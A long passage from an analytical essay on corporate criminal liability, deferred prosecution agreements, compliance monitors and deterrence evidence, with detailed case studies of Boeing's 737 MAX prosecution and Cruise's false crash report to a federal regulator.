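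Krawiec (2005) argues in *Organizational Misconduct* that since the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations appeared in 1991, American law has moved from strict liability towards liability that depends on whether the organisation took due care. Courts and agencies usually judge this by looking for an internal compliance system, so a company may buy training videos and a telephone hotline and change nothing else. Arlen and Kraakman thought that the guidelines did not give firms the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report. More recently, Coffee has argued in *Crime and the Corporation* that leniency should reward only objective conduct that generates deterrence.

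This problem could be especially serious with AI agents. A company that uses an agent often decides how much of the agent's activity to log, and under strict liability a complete log may mainly help the prosecution.

### Changing how the company works

Courts can also order a company to change. *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* lists probation, compliance programmes, community service and restitution among the penalties the federal guidelines allow alongside fines. Coffee favoured probation because a company would often rather pay a fine than change how it does business, and a judge supervising the company can demand the change directly. Prosecutors can also obtain reforms by agreeing to defer a prosecution.

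Pacific Gas & Electric, a Californian utility, was already on probation when it caused the fire that led it to plead guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter. A jury had convicted it in 2016 of safety offences and obstruction after one of its gas pipelines exploded, and the judge imposed five years' probation, the longest term available. When the probation ended in January 2022, the supervising judge, William Alsup, wrote that the company had started at least 31 wildfires during that time, killing 113 people.

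This was a clear failure to protect the public, but it is less clear how much probation was to blame. The original case concerned gas pipelines, and Alsup added conditions about trees and power lines only after fires had begun. There was also no similar utility that wasn't on probation to compare it with. Still, the case shows that a judge can do little in five years about a network that needs many years of repairs.

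Taking away a company's licence or excluding it from public contracts is a much stronger threat, but the authorities seldom carry it out. *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* notes that governments are reluctant to bar their contractors because they rely on them. A company that supplies fighter jets may escape exclusion because the government cannot replace it, unlike an insurer's clerk, who is easy to punish because she is replaceable.

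Companies can also supply a substitute to take the punishment. A conviction for illegally promoting the painkiller Bextra would probably have excluded Pfizer from America's public health insurance programmes. According to CNN's *Feds Found Pfizer Too Big to Nail* (2010), prosecutors instead accepted a guilty plea in 2009 from a subsidiary that had never sold a pill. The subsidiary had been incorporated in 2007, on the same day that Pfizer's lawyers agreed to an earlier guilty plea. Pfizer paid $2.3 billion to settle the Bextra case and related claims, but the exclusion, which might have threatened its future business, applied only to the subsidiary.

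### Arthur Andersen

Prosecutors are reluctant to convict large companies in large part because of what happened to Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five biggest accounting firms. Its staff destroyed documents about their client Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Prosecutors charged the firm in March 2002, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had done no work for Enron.

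Arthur Andersen was sentenced to a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. The firm suffered more from losing clients, who began to leave before the trial, and from rules that bar convicted firms from auditing public companies. In 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

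Andersen's fate seems to have been unusual. *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* cites Gabriel Markoff's (2013) finding that no public company convicted of a federal crime between 2001 and 2010 went out of business as a result. This is good evidence that conviction does not normally destroy a company. But prosecutors chose which companies to prosecute, and may have offered agreements to the ones most likely to collapse. Andersen was also a partnership, so a study of public companies would not have included it, and its business depended on its reputation for honesty.

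The paper also treats the survival of convicted companies as evidence that convictions do not deter. That does not follow, because a company can survive a conviction and still behave better afterwards. Finding out whether convictions deter requires studies that measure offending.

### What the deterrence studies found

Simpson, Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, reviewed the available studies on whether laws, punishments and regulation reduce corporate offending. Punitive sanctions, such as fines and prosecutions, did not consistently deter individuals or companies, and their average effects were close to zero. Regulatory policies such as inspections did somewhat better, though not consistently for companies. Offending fell most reliably in studies of several measures used together. A follow-up by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), *What Works?*,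 reached similar conclusions and suggested that regular inspections may have a substantial effect when regulators also educate or cooperate with the industry.

The evidence behind these averages is weak. Few of the studies were experiments on real companies. Many studies of individuals asked managers or business students whether they would break the law in an imaginary situation, and their answers may not predict what they would do at work. Studies of companies often rely on recorded violations, which can rise under stricter enforcement even while actual offending falls. Regulators also tend to punish the worst companies, which may still offend more than others afterwards even if the punishment improved their behaviour. An average near zero could therefore hide a real effect, and it also combines offences as different as pollution and fraud.

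The better results for inspections make economic sense, because inspections raise the chance of detection and so reduce the fine needed for deterrence. If they raised that chance from 8% to 50% for Coffee's $10 million company, any fine above $2 million would be enough, and the company could pay it.

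## Deferred prosecution and whether companies offend again

American prosecutors can get a company to accept inspections and reforms without convicting it. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), they charge the company with a crime, suspend the case, and drop it if the company keeps to agreed terms for a few years. In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), they promise not to charge the company in return for similar terms. Because the terms apply to the company, they can require it to change a sales quota or bonus plan that firing clerks would leave in place.

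### How an agreement works

Suppose federal prosecutors learn that the insurer's clerks have been forging signatures. The insurer's lawyers will usually run their own investigation and hand over the results. The prosecutors then weigh a list of factors, which grew from eight in 1999 to ten by 2015 (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023, *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*). They include how widespread the wrongdoing was, whether the company came forward, and how badly a conviction would hurt people who were not to blame.

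If the prosecutors offer a DPA, the two sides negotiate its terms. The insurer admits to a written statement of facts, pays a penalty and promises reforms. The prosecutors file the charge and the agreement in a federal court, and the case pauses while the agreement runs. If they are satisfied when it ends, they ask the judge to dismiss the charge. If they decide that the insurer has broken the terms, they can go ahead with the prosecution, and the insurer's admissions make a conviction very likely. Prosecutors seldom declare a breach, although they did so with Boeing in 2024. With an NPA, prosecutors file no charge, so no judge is involved.

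Gallo and her colleagues collected 193 agreements that the Justice Department made with listed companies between 2001 and 2019. The average agreement lasted 30 months. The average penalty was $95 million, but half the companies paid about $17 million or less. Prosecutors required a new or better compliance programme in 82% of the agreements, changes to the board in 51%, and changes to accounting methods or internal controls in 43%. In 31%, the company had to hire a monitor, an outsider who checks its progress and reports to the government.

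An American judge can reject a DPA but hardly ever does. Reilly (2018), in *Sweetheart Deals, Deferred Prosecution, and Making a Mockery*, objects that these agreements escape the meaningful review that judges give to plea bargains. England and Wales, which introduced DPAs in 2014, give the judge a much larger role. Both during the negotiations and before the agreement takes effect, a judge must be satisfied that it serves the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. The judge gives the final approval, with reasons, in open court. Canada has also required court approval since it introduced similar agreements in 2018 (De Franco, Small and Wahid, 2019, *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance*). Such review makes it harder to hide a lenient deal, but the judge still relies largely on facts that both sides want accepted.

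American prosecutors made fewer than five agreements a year before 2003, according to Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime*. Their use grew quickly after the Justice Department endorsed them that year, partly in response to the collapse of Arthur Andersen. Haugh and McCartney (2024) count an average of 38 agreements and 136 corporate convictions a year from 2012 to 2021. Agreements have since become less common. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2024 Year-End Update* lists 22 agreements and 75 guilty pleas for 2024.

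### What prosecutors reward

Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2025*, a guide for lawyers, explains that American authorities can reward a company for reporting itself and cooperating, even by taking no action. The Justice Department's Criminal Division made this more predictable in May 2025. Under its revised policy, a company that reports its own offence, cooperates fully and puts things right will escape prosecution if there are no aggravating circumstances, but it must give up what it gained. A company that narrowly misses these conditions gets an NPA and a fine 75% below the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines. Other companies that cooperate can have their fines cut by up to 50%.

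To earn full credit for putting things right, a company has to analyse and address the root causes of the offence and discipline those responsible, including people who failed to supervise. The policy rewards changes to both the system and its components, but dismissals are much easier to prove. The insurer could give prosecutors a list of dismissed clerks within a week. Finding out whether the quota caused the forgeries would take longer, and the insurer might lose sales as a result.

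Gallo and her colleagues found that prosecutors credited companies with remedial measures in 80% of the agreements and with personnel changes in 28.5%. In about 60% of cases the company had changed its chief executive between the offence and the year before the agreement, so prosecutors were often negotiating with someone who had not been in charge when the offence occurred.

A company that would avoid a fine by reporting itself may still do better financially by staying silent. Suppose the insurer discovers that a practice has earned it $10 million, and the authorities have a 20% chance of finding out. If it reports itself, it avoids a fine but gives up the $10 million. If it stays silent and is caught, it might have to repay the $10 million and pay a $10 million fine, so silence has an expected cost of only $4 million. A whistleblower or a suspicious auditor could raise the chance of detection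 considerably, which would make reporting more attractive. Slightly under half of the companies in the 193 agreements, all of which came before the 2025 policy, had disclosed the wrongdoing voluntarily.

### Penalties below the guidelines

The sentencing guidelines calculate a company's fine by multiplying a base amount, often the company's gain or the victims' loss, according to how blameworthy the company is. Prosecutors who negotiate an agreement can go below the result. Haugh and McCartney examined ten years of agreements over foreign bribery and found penalties consistently below the low end of the guideline range. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kaleb Byars on the Case for Judicial Review of Deferred Prosecution Agreements* reports that Byars, a law professor, found penalties below that range in about two-thirds of the 39 DPAs made between 2021 and 2024. Byars concludes that American judges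 should have to review DPAs.

A discount can be justified, but only if it rewards something that makes detection more likely. Under Arlen and Kraakman's scheme of two fines, companies also pay much less if they monitor their staff and report what they find. A company that cooperates only after investigators arrive has done less to earn a discount.

Even the full fine can be too low to deter. Under the guidelines, the fine for a company that gained $10 million would normally start at $10 million to $20 million, before adjustments for its size, record and cooperation. If the company is fined $10 million and also repays the gain, it pays $20 million in total, or $17.5 million with a 25% discount on the fine. In the earlier example, where the chance of detection was one in five, the penalty had to exceed $50 million before the practice stopped being worthwhile. The discount makes the shortfall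 slightly worse, but most of it arises because the fine isn't raised to account for offences that go undetected.

Some scholars argue that agreements are too lenient even when the fine is the same, because a company avoids the disgrace of a conviction. Cindy Alexander and Jennifer Arlen disagree, pointing out in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Debate Heats Up Over Use of Deferred Prosecution Agreements* that prosecutors can attach the same charges, admitted facts, payments and reforms to an agreement as to a guilty plea. In their view, a company's reputation suffers mainly because of what it did, which the public learns either way.

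Grenadier and Grenadier (2024) argue in *An Equilibrium Model of Deferred Prosecution Agreements* that a DPA, unlike a plea, lets a company keep to the terms or, if the case against it weakens over time, break them and fight the case in court. This option is valuable to the company, especially in a long agreement, so prosecutors should be able to demand a larger penalty for a DPA than for a plea. If the penalties are the same, the DPA is the better deal for the company.

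### Comparing agreements with guilty pleas

Critics of the agreements often point to companies that have had several. Public Citizen, an American consumer group that campaigns for more prosecutions, reviewed the record in 2019 and concluded that the agreements do not prevent reoffending. It found that most of the companies that had faced repeated criminal enforcement and still avoided prosecution were large multinationals, and that most of these had avoided it more than once. This is good evidence that prosecutors give second chances, but it does not show that convictions would have worked better, because it leaves out companies that had one agreement and did not reoffend, as well as those that pleaded guilty and offended again. *Ethics of Deferred Prosecution Agreements for MNEs Culpable of Foreign Corruption* reaches the same conclusion as Public Citizen from selected cases of multinationals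 that reoffended, and has the same weakness.

Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, looked at both agreements and guilty pleas, and obtained a mixed result. She followed listed American companies that settled federal criminal cases between 2003 and 2018, and compared how their conduct changed after an agreement with how it changed after a guilty plea. She looked at several kinds of later misconduct, and the answer depended on which one she measured:

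- Companies with agreements became less likely to face another federal prosecution. They also became less likely to face action over their accounts by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. She found no similar improvement after guilty pleas.
- Companies with agreements were more likely than those that pleaded guilty to break federal, state or local regulations afterwards.
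- Among companies that had committed financial crimes, both groups became more likely to have to correct their published accounts. Those that pleaded guilty were more likely to have weak internal controls.

Shirley suggests that the required reforms explain the fall in serious offences. That is possible, because a guilty plea usually ends the prosecutors' involvement, while an agreement can force a company to spend heavily on compliance. Walmart paid $137 million under its 2019 agreement over foreign bribery, but estimated that its investigations and compliance improvements had cost more than $900 million.

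But her measure of later crime depends on decisions by the Justice Department. Prosecutors who have just announced that an agreement reformed a company may be reluctant to charge it again, or may deal with the next offence more quietly. Regulators outside the department don't have that stake in the agreement, and their figures showed the opposite. However, regulatory violations are usually less serious and more numerous, so a company could reduce its fraud while its factories continued to break safety rules.

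Shirley also found that most repeat offenders in her data had settled through agreements, as Public Citizen would predict. She found the lower risk of a new prosecution only after adjusting for other differences between the companies.

### Who gets an agreement

Those differences are large because prosecutors choose which companies to offer agreements. According to Gallo and her colleagues, about 13% of all federal corporate cases end in an agreement, but more than half of those against listed companies do. The typical company that pleads guilty is therefore much smaller than the typical company with an agreement, although studies limited to listed companies avoid the most extreme differences.

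The authorities record more offences by larger companies. A bank with 200,000 employees and a dozen regulators will have more recorded violations than a family firm with 50 employees, even if its staff are just as honest. A deferred prosecution agreement raises the number further, because the company has promised to disclose what it finds. Both effects make agreements look less effective at preventing repeat offences than they are.

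Selection can also make deferred prosecution look more effective than it is. Prosecutors are supposed to prefer it for companies that came forward and have already begun to reform, and those companies might have offended less however prosecutors handled their cases. Researchers can adjust for size, industry and past violations, but not for what prosecutors learned about the managers in private meetings.

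De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019) compared 109 companies that had agreements with 496 that the government had prosecuted. After three years, shareholder returns were 21.4 percentage points lower in the companies with agreements, and growth in sales and employment was about 11 points lower. They infer that agreements fail to protect innocent people from the effects of punishment. But the comparison is hard to interpret, because prosecutors offer agreements where they expect a conviction to do the most damage. Companies that were already fragile could have lost more sales and jobs than the others under any form of settlement.

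### What happens when the monitor leaves

The comparison between companies with and without monitors is more convincing, because every company in it had an agreement. Gallo and her colleagues compared the 59 companies that had to hire a monitor with the 134 that did not. They counted violations using Violation Tracker, a public database of penalties from 47 federal agencies. They measured how each company's record changed over time, which largely removed the effect of lasting differences in size between companies.

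Monitors have considerable power. Bristol-Myers Squibb, a drug company, accepted a monitor in 2005 after prosecutors accused it of securities fraud. The monitor could require any step he thought necessary to comply with the agreement, and the company's managers saw his reports only after the Justice Department had reviewed them. He uncovered unrelated antitrust violations, and the chief executive lost his job.

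While a monitor was in place, companies committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than those without one. The average company had 46 recorded violations over twenty years, or about six during a typical 31-month monitorship, so a monitor prevented perhaps one or two. After monitors left, the difference shrank to between 3% and 10%, too little to distinguish from chance.

Prosecutors also chose which companies got monitors, and they picked those with worse offences and fewer independent directors. But violations at companies with and without monitors had followed similar trends before the agreements, and the result held when the researchers matched companies on size, penalties and the wording of their agreements. Whether a company got a monitor also depended partly on chance, since some administrations favoured monitors more than others. To test whether regulators went easier on companies while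 they had monitors, the researchers looked at inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency and found no drop.

They attribute the improvement to a temporary change in the company's habits, which they measured by counting words related to ethics and compliance in executives' answers to investors' questions. The count rose by about a quarter while monitors were in place. They report that the change did not last, but their estimate for the years after the monitors left is just as high, though less certain. What executives tell investors is also a poor guide to what happens in a branch or a factory. A simpler explanation is that companies behave better when someone is likely to catch them, which fits the earlier evidence on inspections.

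The same study offers some evidence on changes that stay in place. The table shows the study's main estimates, converted to percentages. Each row compares companies that had the requirement with those that did not, relative to the years up to the offence.

| Requirement in the agreement | Fewer violations between offence and agreement | Fewer violations during the agreement | Fewer violations afterwards |
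|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 6% (may be chance) | 23% | 9% (may be chance) |
| Better compliance programme | 8% (may be chance) | 24% | 18% (may be chance) |
| Changes to the board | 7% (may be chance) | 19% | 15% |
| Changes to accounting or internal controls | 19% | 26% | 26% |

Accounting changes show the largest lasting difference, but most of it had appeared before the companies signed their agreements. Perhaps the companies that prosecutors told to fix their accounts had already started. The evidence on board changes is more persuasive, because the gap opened only once the agreement began and most of it remained afterwards. When the researchers matched similar companies, the lasting difference was larger, at 24%. The figure for compliance programmes is also fairly large, but so many agreements required one that few companies were left for comparison.

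These results give tentative support to the argument from replaceability. A monitor watches the company but leaves in place whatever tempted its staff to offend, so the old conduct can return once the monitor has gone. Changing the board also replaces people, but directors can alter targets and pay. None of these studies tested the effect of the companies' own dismissals. In the companies without monitors, however, violations after the agreement returned to about the level of the years up to the offence, even though more than half of these companies had changed their chief executive.

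For the insurer, the difference would depend on what the agreement required. A monitor who telephoned a sample of customers each month would soon discover forged signatures, and the clerks would know it. If the quota were still forty policies a month when he left, they would have the same reason to forge and less chance of being caught. An agreement that abolished the quota would remove that reason, but it could not stop the insurer from bringing the quota back after the 30 months.

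## Boeing and Cruise: two deferred prosecutions followed through

Two American cases show more clearly than averages over hundreds of companies what a deferred prosecution agreement changes inside a company, and what happens when prosecutors decide it has failed. In each, an automated system had harmed people, employees had given a safety regulator an incomplete account of what happened or how the system worked, and prosecutors charged the company over that account. Boeing broke its agreement and still avoided a conviction. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis, signed its agreement less than a month before its owner gave up on the taxi business.

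### The 737 MAX crashes and the charge

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 more. Boeing had added flight-control software to the plane to allow for its larger engines (Yamat and Stengle, 2025, *Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge*). On both flights the software pushed the nose down repeatedly because of faulty readings from a single sensor, and the pilots could not regain control. Boeing's manuals did not mention the software, and most pilots did not know about it. After the second crash, regulators grounded the plane worldwide for 20 months.

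The criminal case concerned what Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the software, not how the software was designed. A group within the FAA had to decide how much extra training pilots of older 737s needed before they flew the new one. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing, two Boeing technical pilots misled this group through half-truths and omissions, so the group set the training requirement on incomplete information. Boeing avoided paying for training in full flight simulators, which it estimated would have cost $243.6 million.

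That saving went to Boeing, not to the two pilots. Boeing was selling the MAX as an updated 737 that needed little new training, in competition with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Congressional investigators later found that it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. Anyone else in the technical pilots' job would have been under the same pressure to keep the requirement low. Still, other Boeing employees, who were not responsible for the training requirement, did tell the FAA that the software now operated more widely than before. They told different officials, who were judging whether the plane was airworthy.

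### An agreement without a monitor

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion was for airlines that had lost money while the plane was grounded, $500 million was for the victims' families, and $243.6 million was a fine.

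The fine only matched what Boeing had saved on simulator training, so the fine by itself was too small to deter misconduct. But Boeing's compensation to airlines alone was seven times that saving, which already gave it a strong financial reason to avoid another crash. It had much less reason to avoid misleading a regulator when doing so would not lead to a crash.

Prosecutors wrote that the offence was not pervasive, that it did not involve many employees and that senior management had not facilitated it. This helped keep the fine down. For a company of Boeing's size, senior managers' involvement would have raised the bottom of the fine range under the sentencing guidelines to about $390 million. Prosecutors also gave these points as a reason for not appointing a monitor, so Boeing reported on its own progress.

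Prosecutors credited Boeing with several reforms it had already made. The board had set up an aerospace safety committee, and the company had brought scattered safety functions into one organisation and tightened its supervision of technical pilots. All its engineers now reported to the chief engineer instead of to the business units. That last change probably changed incentives the most, because an engineer who raised an expensive problem no longer reported to a manager who had to meet a budget.

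The agreement also noted "significant changes" in top leadership. Boeing had dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. His replacement, David Calhoun, had been on the board since 2009.

### The trial of one pilot

Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, was the only person prosecutors charged. They accused him of defrauding airlines, and in March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him. His main defence was that he was a scapegoat for much wider failures at Boeing. Juries do not give reasons, so the jurors may have accepted that defence or may simply have doubted that he meant to deceive anyone.

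Forkner left Boeing in July 2018, three months before the first crash and long before his trial, and the other technical pilot in the case took over his job. A conviction might have frightened future technical pilots into being more candid with the FAA, but it would not have affected whoever agreed to a contract under which simulator training would cost Boeing $1 million a plane.

### The missing bolts and the breach

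On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's agreement was due to end, a panel filling an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. The Delaware judge Morgan Zurn describes the cause in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). The body of the plane had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. To reach them, workers at Boeing's factory removed the four bolts holding the panel in place. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening such a panel. They replaced the rivets and closed the panel, but they did not put the bolts back, record the removal or inspect the work.

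It would be hard to blame this on one person. Boeing had laid off and rehired many employees during the pandemic, so even if it had dismissed everyone on that shift, an inexperienced workforce would still have been repairing a supplier's defects out of sequence. The FAA instead dealt with the company. It audited Boeing and Spirit, alleged 97 instances of noncompliance, and effectively capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 planes a month until it was satisfied with Boeing's plans. The cap was an unusual penalty because it stopped Boeing from gaining anything by speeding up production.

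In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the DPA by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. A false record of manufacturing work can be fraud, although leaving out bolts is not. Boeing's workers stamp a record to certify that they have finished a step, and the DPA required controls on manufacturing records. According to a 2023 report to the board's audit committee, improper stamping had been steady since 2021 despite new training, because employees were confused.

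It is uncertain how much weight the prosecutors put on this. Even the federal judge in the criminal case, Reed O'Connor, later wrote that it was "not clear" what Boeing had done to breach the agreement. But according to AviationPros' *Boeing Execs Prioritized Production Over Quality, DOJ Says*, prosecutors connected the crashes with the more recent assembly errors in documents filed that July, and accused executives of caring more about output than quality.

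If they were right, the incentive behind the first offence still existed in another part of the company after the agreement. Boeing had reorganised its technical pilots and engineers, and no one has shown that either group misled the FAA again. The new failure was in the factory. Boeing did not announce until March 2024, more than three years after signing the agreement, that safety and quality would determine 60% of annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft division. Calhoun left later that year.

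### From a guilty plea to no conviction

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a second fine, serve three years' probation under an independent monitor, and invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety (Fortune, 2024). Some of the victims' families wanted a trial. Nadia Milleron, whose daughter Samya Stumo died in Ethiopia, thought the plea was much better than the 2021 deal, according to another Fortune report.

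O'Connor rejected the plea in December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the prosecutors' choice of monitor. He also objected to the plan to consider diversity in choosing the monitor. In May 2025 the prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge, rather than negotiating a stronger agreement or going to trial.

| | 2021 DPA | 2024 plea, rejected | 2025 NPA |
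|---|---|---|---|
| New fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| New money for victims' families | $500 million | For the judge to decide | $444.5 million |
| Required spending on compliance and safety | No fixed sum | $455 million | $455 million |
| Outside supervision | None, but Boeing reports to prosecutors | Independent monitor | Consultant chosen by Boeing |
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |

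The prosecutors argued that the NPA secured money and reforms immediately, while a jury might acquit Boeing as another jury had acquitted Forkner. They calculated that the two fines together came to the legal maximum. They also thought Boeing had made "meaningful progress", and the U.S. Department of Justice gave it credit in the NPA for structural and leadership changes during the DPA period. This credit is awkward because the department had also found that Boeing broke the DPA during that period.

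The Justice Department said the families of 110 victims either supported settling the case before trial or did not oppose the deal. Nearly 100 families opposed it, arguing that Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction, that the fine was not really the maximum and that nobody independent would oversee the company.

O'Connor agreed with much of this. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the supposed risk of acquittal "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. He thought Forkner's acquittal did little to help the prosecutors' argument, because Forkner had blamed Boeing's culture, and O'Connor read the charge and the facts Boeing had admitted as aimed at that same culture.

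This is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' view in 2021 that the offence was not pervasive. But O'Connor has the stronger argument about the risk of acquittal. A jury can always acquit, but prosecutors seldom have so much in their favour. Boeing had promised not to dispute the facts and had agreed to let prosecutors alone decide whether it had breached the agreement.

The prosecutors had a stronger argument about the money. If they had calculated the maximum correctly, a conviction would not have brought a larger fine. But it would have allowed probation with a monitor. O'Connor pointed out that a year earlier the government had insisted on a monitor because Boeing could not repair its culture by itself, and now it trusted Boeing to do so with a consultant Boeing would choose. Evidence from other agreements also suggests that companies commit fewer violations while a monitor is present,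 so the families lost a practical benefit as well as a conviction.

Even so, O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. Under the precedents that bound him, a judge who thinks a dismissal is against the public interest can refuse it only if he finds that the prosecutors acted in bad faith or gave no real reasons, and O'Connor found neither.

### The appeal courts and the families

Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband Mick died in Ethiopia, led the families' appeal. On 31 March 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled against them in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*. The judges held that they could no longer consider the complaint about the DPA, because Boeing's breach had released prosecutors from that agreement, and that the law on victims' rights gave them no power to decide whether the dismissal served the public interest. But they confirmed that prosecutors can revive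 the charge if Boeing breaks the NPA.

Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, criticized the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*. O'Connor had found in 2022 that prosecutors broke the law by negotiating the DPA without consulting the families. When the families asked the appeals court for a remedy in 2023, it told them they had come too early, and by 2026 they were too late. The court applied an ordinary rule about expired contracts, but the effect is strange because Boeing's own breach ended the families' complaint about the agreement.

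On 22 May 2026 the court refused to rehear the case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The criminal proceedings had lasted more than five years without a conviction of Boeing or anyone who worked there.

Ryan had more success in a civil court. AFP's *US jury awards $29 mn damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family* (2026) reports that a Chicago jury awarded her family $29 million in August 2026, three months after another jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo. Ryan also heard Boeing accept full responsibility in open court for the Ethiopian crash, according to Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Her lawyer said she had wanted accountability from a jury rather than money directly from Boeing. Most other families had settled on undisclosed terms.

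### Why the directors won

Shareholders have twice sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. In 2021 Zurn allowed most of the first case to go ahead, ruling that the first crash was a "red flag" that the board should have heeded (Carrier Management, 2021). The parties settled for $237.5 million, paid to Boeing, and a long list of reforms. The board kept its safety committee, promised to include at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the posts of chief executive and chair.

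After the panel blew off, shareholders sued again. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) describes their theory that a company should face stiffer liability if it misbehaves, reforms and then fails again. Zurn dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, even grossly negligent directors are not personally liable for poor oversight unless they acted in bad faith, knowing that they were neglecting their duty.

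Boeing's directors discussed safety at every board meeting, and the safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders filled 95 pages describing reports the directors had received about defects, tools, records and staffing, and treated nearly all of them as warnings the directors had ignored. Zurn replied that this reasoning would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

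She had good reason to worry about that, because directors will want fewer reports if every report they receive can later be used against them. But the ruling also makes it fairly easy for directors to protect themselves. The directors learned from the report on improper stamping that two years of effort had produced no meaningful improvement, and Zurn took this as a sign that managers were working on the problem. The reforms that came out of the first case therefore helped the directors win the second. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) welcomed the decision and described a documented effort to monitor the company as a "bulwark" against liability.

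Another group of investors has accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety before the blowout. In July 2026 an appeals court ruled that they could not proceed as a class, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). Unless that changes, each investor would have to sue separately, which is seldom worthwhile for small shareholders.

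### What Cruise left out of its report

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car's sensors and software failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The next morning Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems stopped the relevant part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the form required details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave the agency the full video the same day, but it did not correct the report then or when it filed another one ten days after the crash. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern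 District of California gives this account in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

In November 2024 prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation, and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement with it. Cruise admitted the offence, paid a $500,000 fine, and promised to run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. The prosecutors' stated reasons for leniency included Cruise's cooperation, its improvements to its operations, and the fact that the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there.

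Prosecutors charged Cruise over a report that people wrote, not over the car's driving, and there would have been no such charge if the report had described the dragging accurately. Prosecutors in the Uber test car case also brought no charge over how the company had designed its system. To charge Cruise over the driving, prosecutors would probably have needed to show that the people who built or tested the car had a guilty state of mind, which is much harder than proving that somebody left an important fact out of a report.

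Removing the employees who handled the report could not have made the cars safer. Cruise had to change the software to do that, and in November 2023 it recalled all 950 of its cars and updated the program that decides what to do after a collision. The employees' departure may have made Cruise's next report more honest, but it is hard to be sure. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, which new employees could easily have picked up from the old ones.

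Cruise had also changed its leadership by then. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and it dismissed nine other senior people in December. California had suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise had taken its driverless fleet off the roads nationwide. General Motors, its main owner, had spent billions of dollars on the company, so a $500,000 fine was trivial compared with losing those permits.

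In December 2024, less than four weeks after prosecutors announced the agreement, General Motors said that it would stop funding Cruise's taxi project because of the cost and growing competition. Cruise had lost a year of driverless service because of the crash, which must have hurt the business, but the prosecution probably made little difference to the decision. General Motors moved the remaining engineers onto driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars and cut about half of Cruise's staff early in 2025. The agreement was meant to last until November 2027, so most of its term fell after the end of the taxi business it was supposed to make safer.

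### Which parts left and what changed

Both companies replaced their chief executives and the people closest to the offence, but they made quite different changes to the rest of the organisation.

| | Boeing | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| What harmed people | Flight software that relied on one sensor | A car that did not detect a person beneath it |
| What prosecutors charged | Misleading the FAA about the software | Leaving the dragging out of a report |
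| Who left | The pilot later put on trial, and two chief executives | The employees found responsible, and the chief executive |
| What changed before or under the DPA | Safety committees and reporting lines | Software and the handling of safety compliance |
| What happened next | Missing bolts, a breach and an NPA | The owner ended the taxi project |

Boeing's case fits the argument from replaceability fairly well. The company changed its pilots, its chief executive and its committees, but according to prosecutors its managers still put production first. The new bonus formula and the FAA's cap on production addressed that priority most directly, and they came only after the blowout. Boeing also shows the limits of sanctioning a company, because it paid more than $2.5 billion and still fell short on compliance within three years.

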